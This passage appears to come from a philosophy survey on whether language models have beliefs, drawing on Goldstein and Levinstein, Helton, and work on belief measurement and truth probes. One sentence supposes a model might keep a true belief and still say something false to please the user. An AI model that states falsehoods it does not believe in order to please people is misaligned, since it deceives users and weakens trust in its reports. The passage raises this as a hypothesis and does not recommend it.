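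Holism can also support the case for beliefs. As Millière and Buckner explain, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from our everyday practice of saying that a model answered a question. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer, so if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are also justified in attributing the beliefs that go with it. The argument from ripple failures relies on the same connection, but it starts from the missing beliefs and concludes that the model didn't really mean its answer. Holism alone doesn't determine which starting point is more secure.

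Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They consider the instability of models' answers across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the case that models do, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, which would explain contradictions between conversations but not within one. Or the model might have stable beliefs that it doesn't always express, perhaps because it wants to please the user. In the Louvre example, the model would then still believe the museum is in Paris and only *say* Rome, which agrees with the evidence that the old fact often survives an edit.

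Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so nothing stored there would qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do change their answers in response to evidence in the prompt. But they accept that, on Helton's view, a model may have occurrent beliefs, held in its activations, and no dispositional ones. If so, knowledge editing targets states that aren't beliefs, and stating the new fact in the prompt comes closer to changing what the model believes.

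The measurements are also open to doubt. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that nobody has shown how to get from the probability of a token to the strength of a belief in a whole proposition. This argument directly challenges the formula Hofweber and colleagues use.

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that, to count as belief-like, a state in a language model should track the truth, be coherent, be detectable by the same method across subjects, and guide the model's output. They concluded that existing methods of measurement didn't meet these conditions. In a related experiment, they found that classifiers trained to recognise true statements from a model's activations did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect a feature that only correlated with truth, such as being a simple affirmative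 sentence. The models had not been edited, so editing can't explain the failure.
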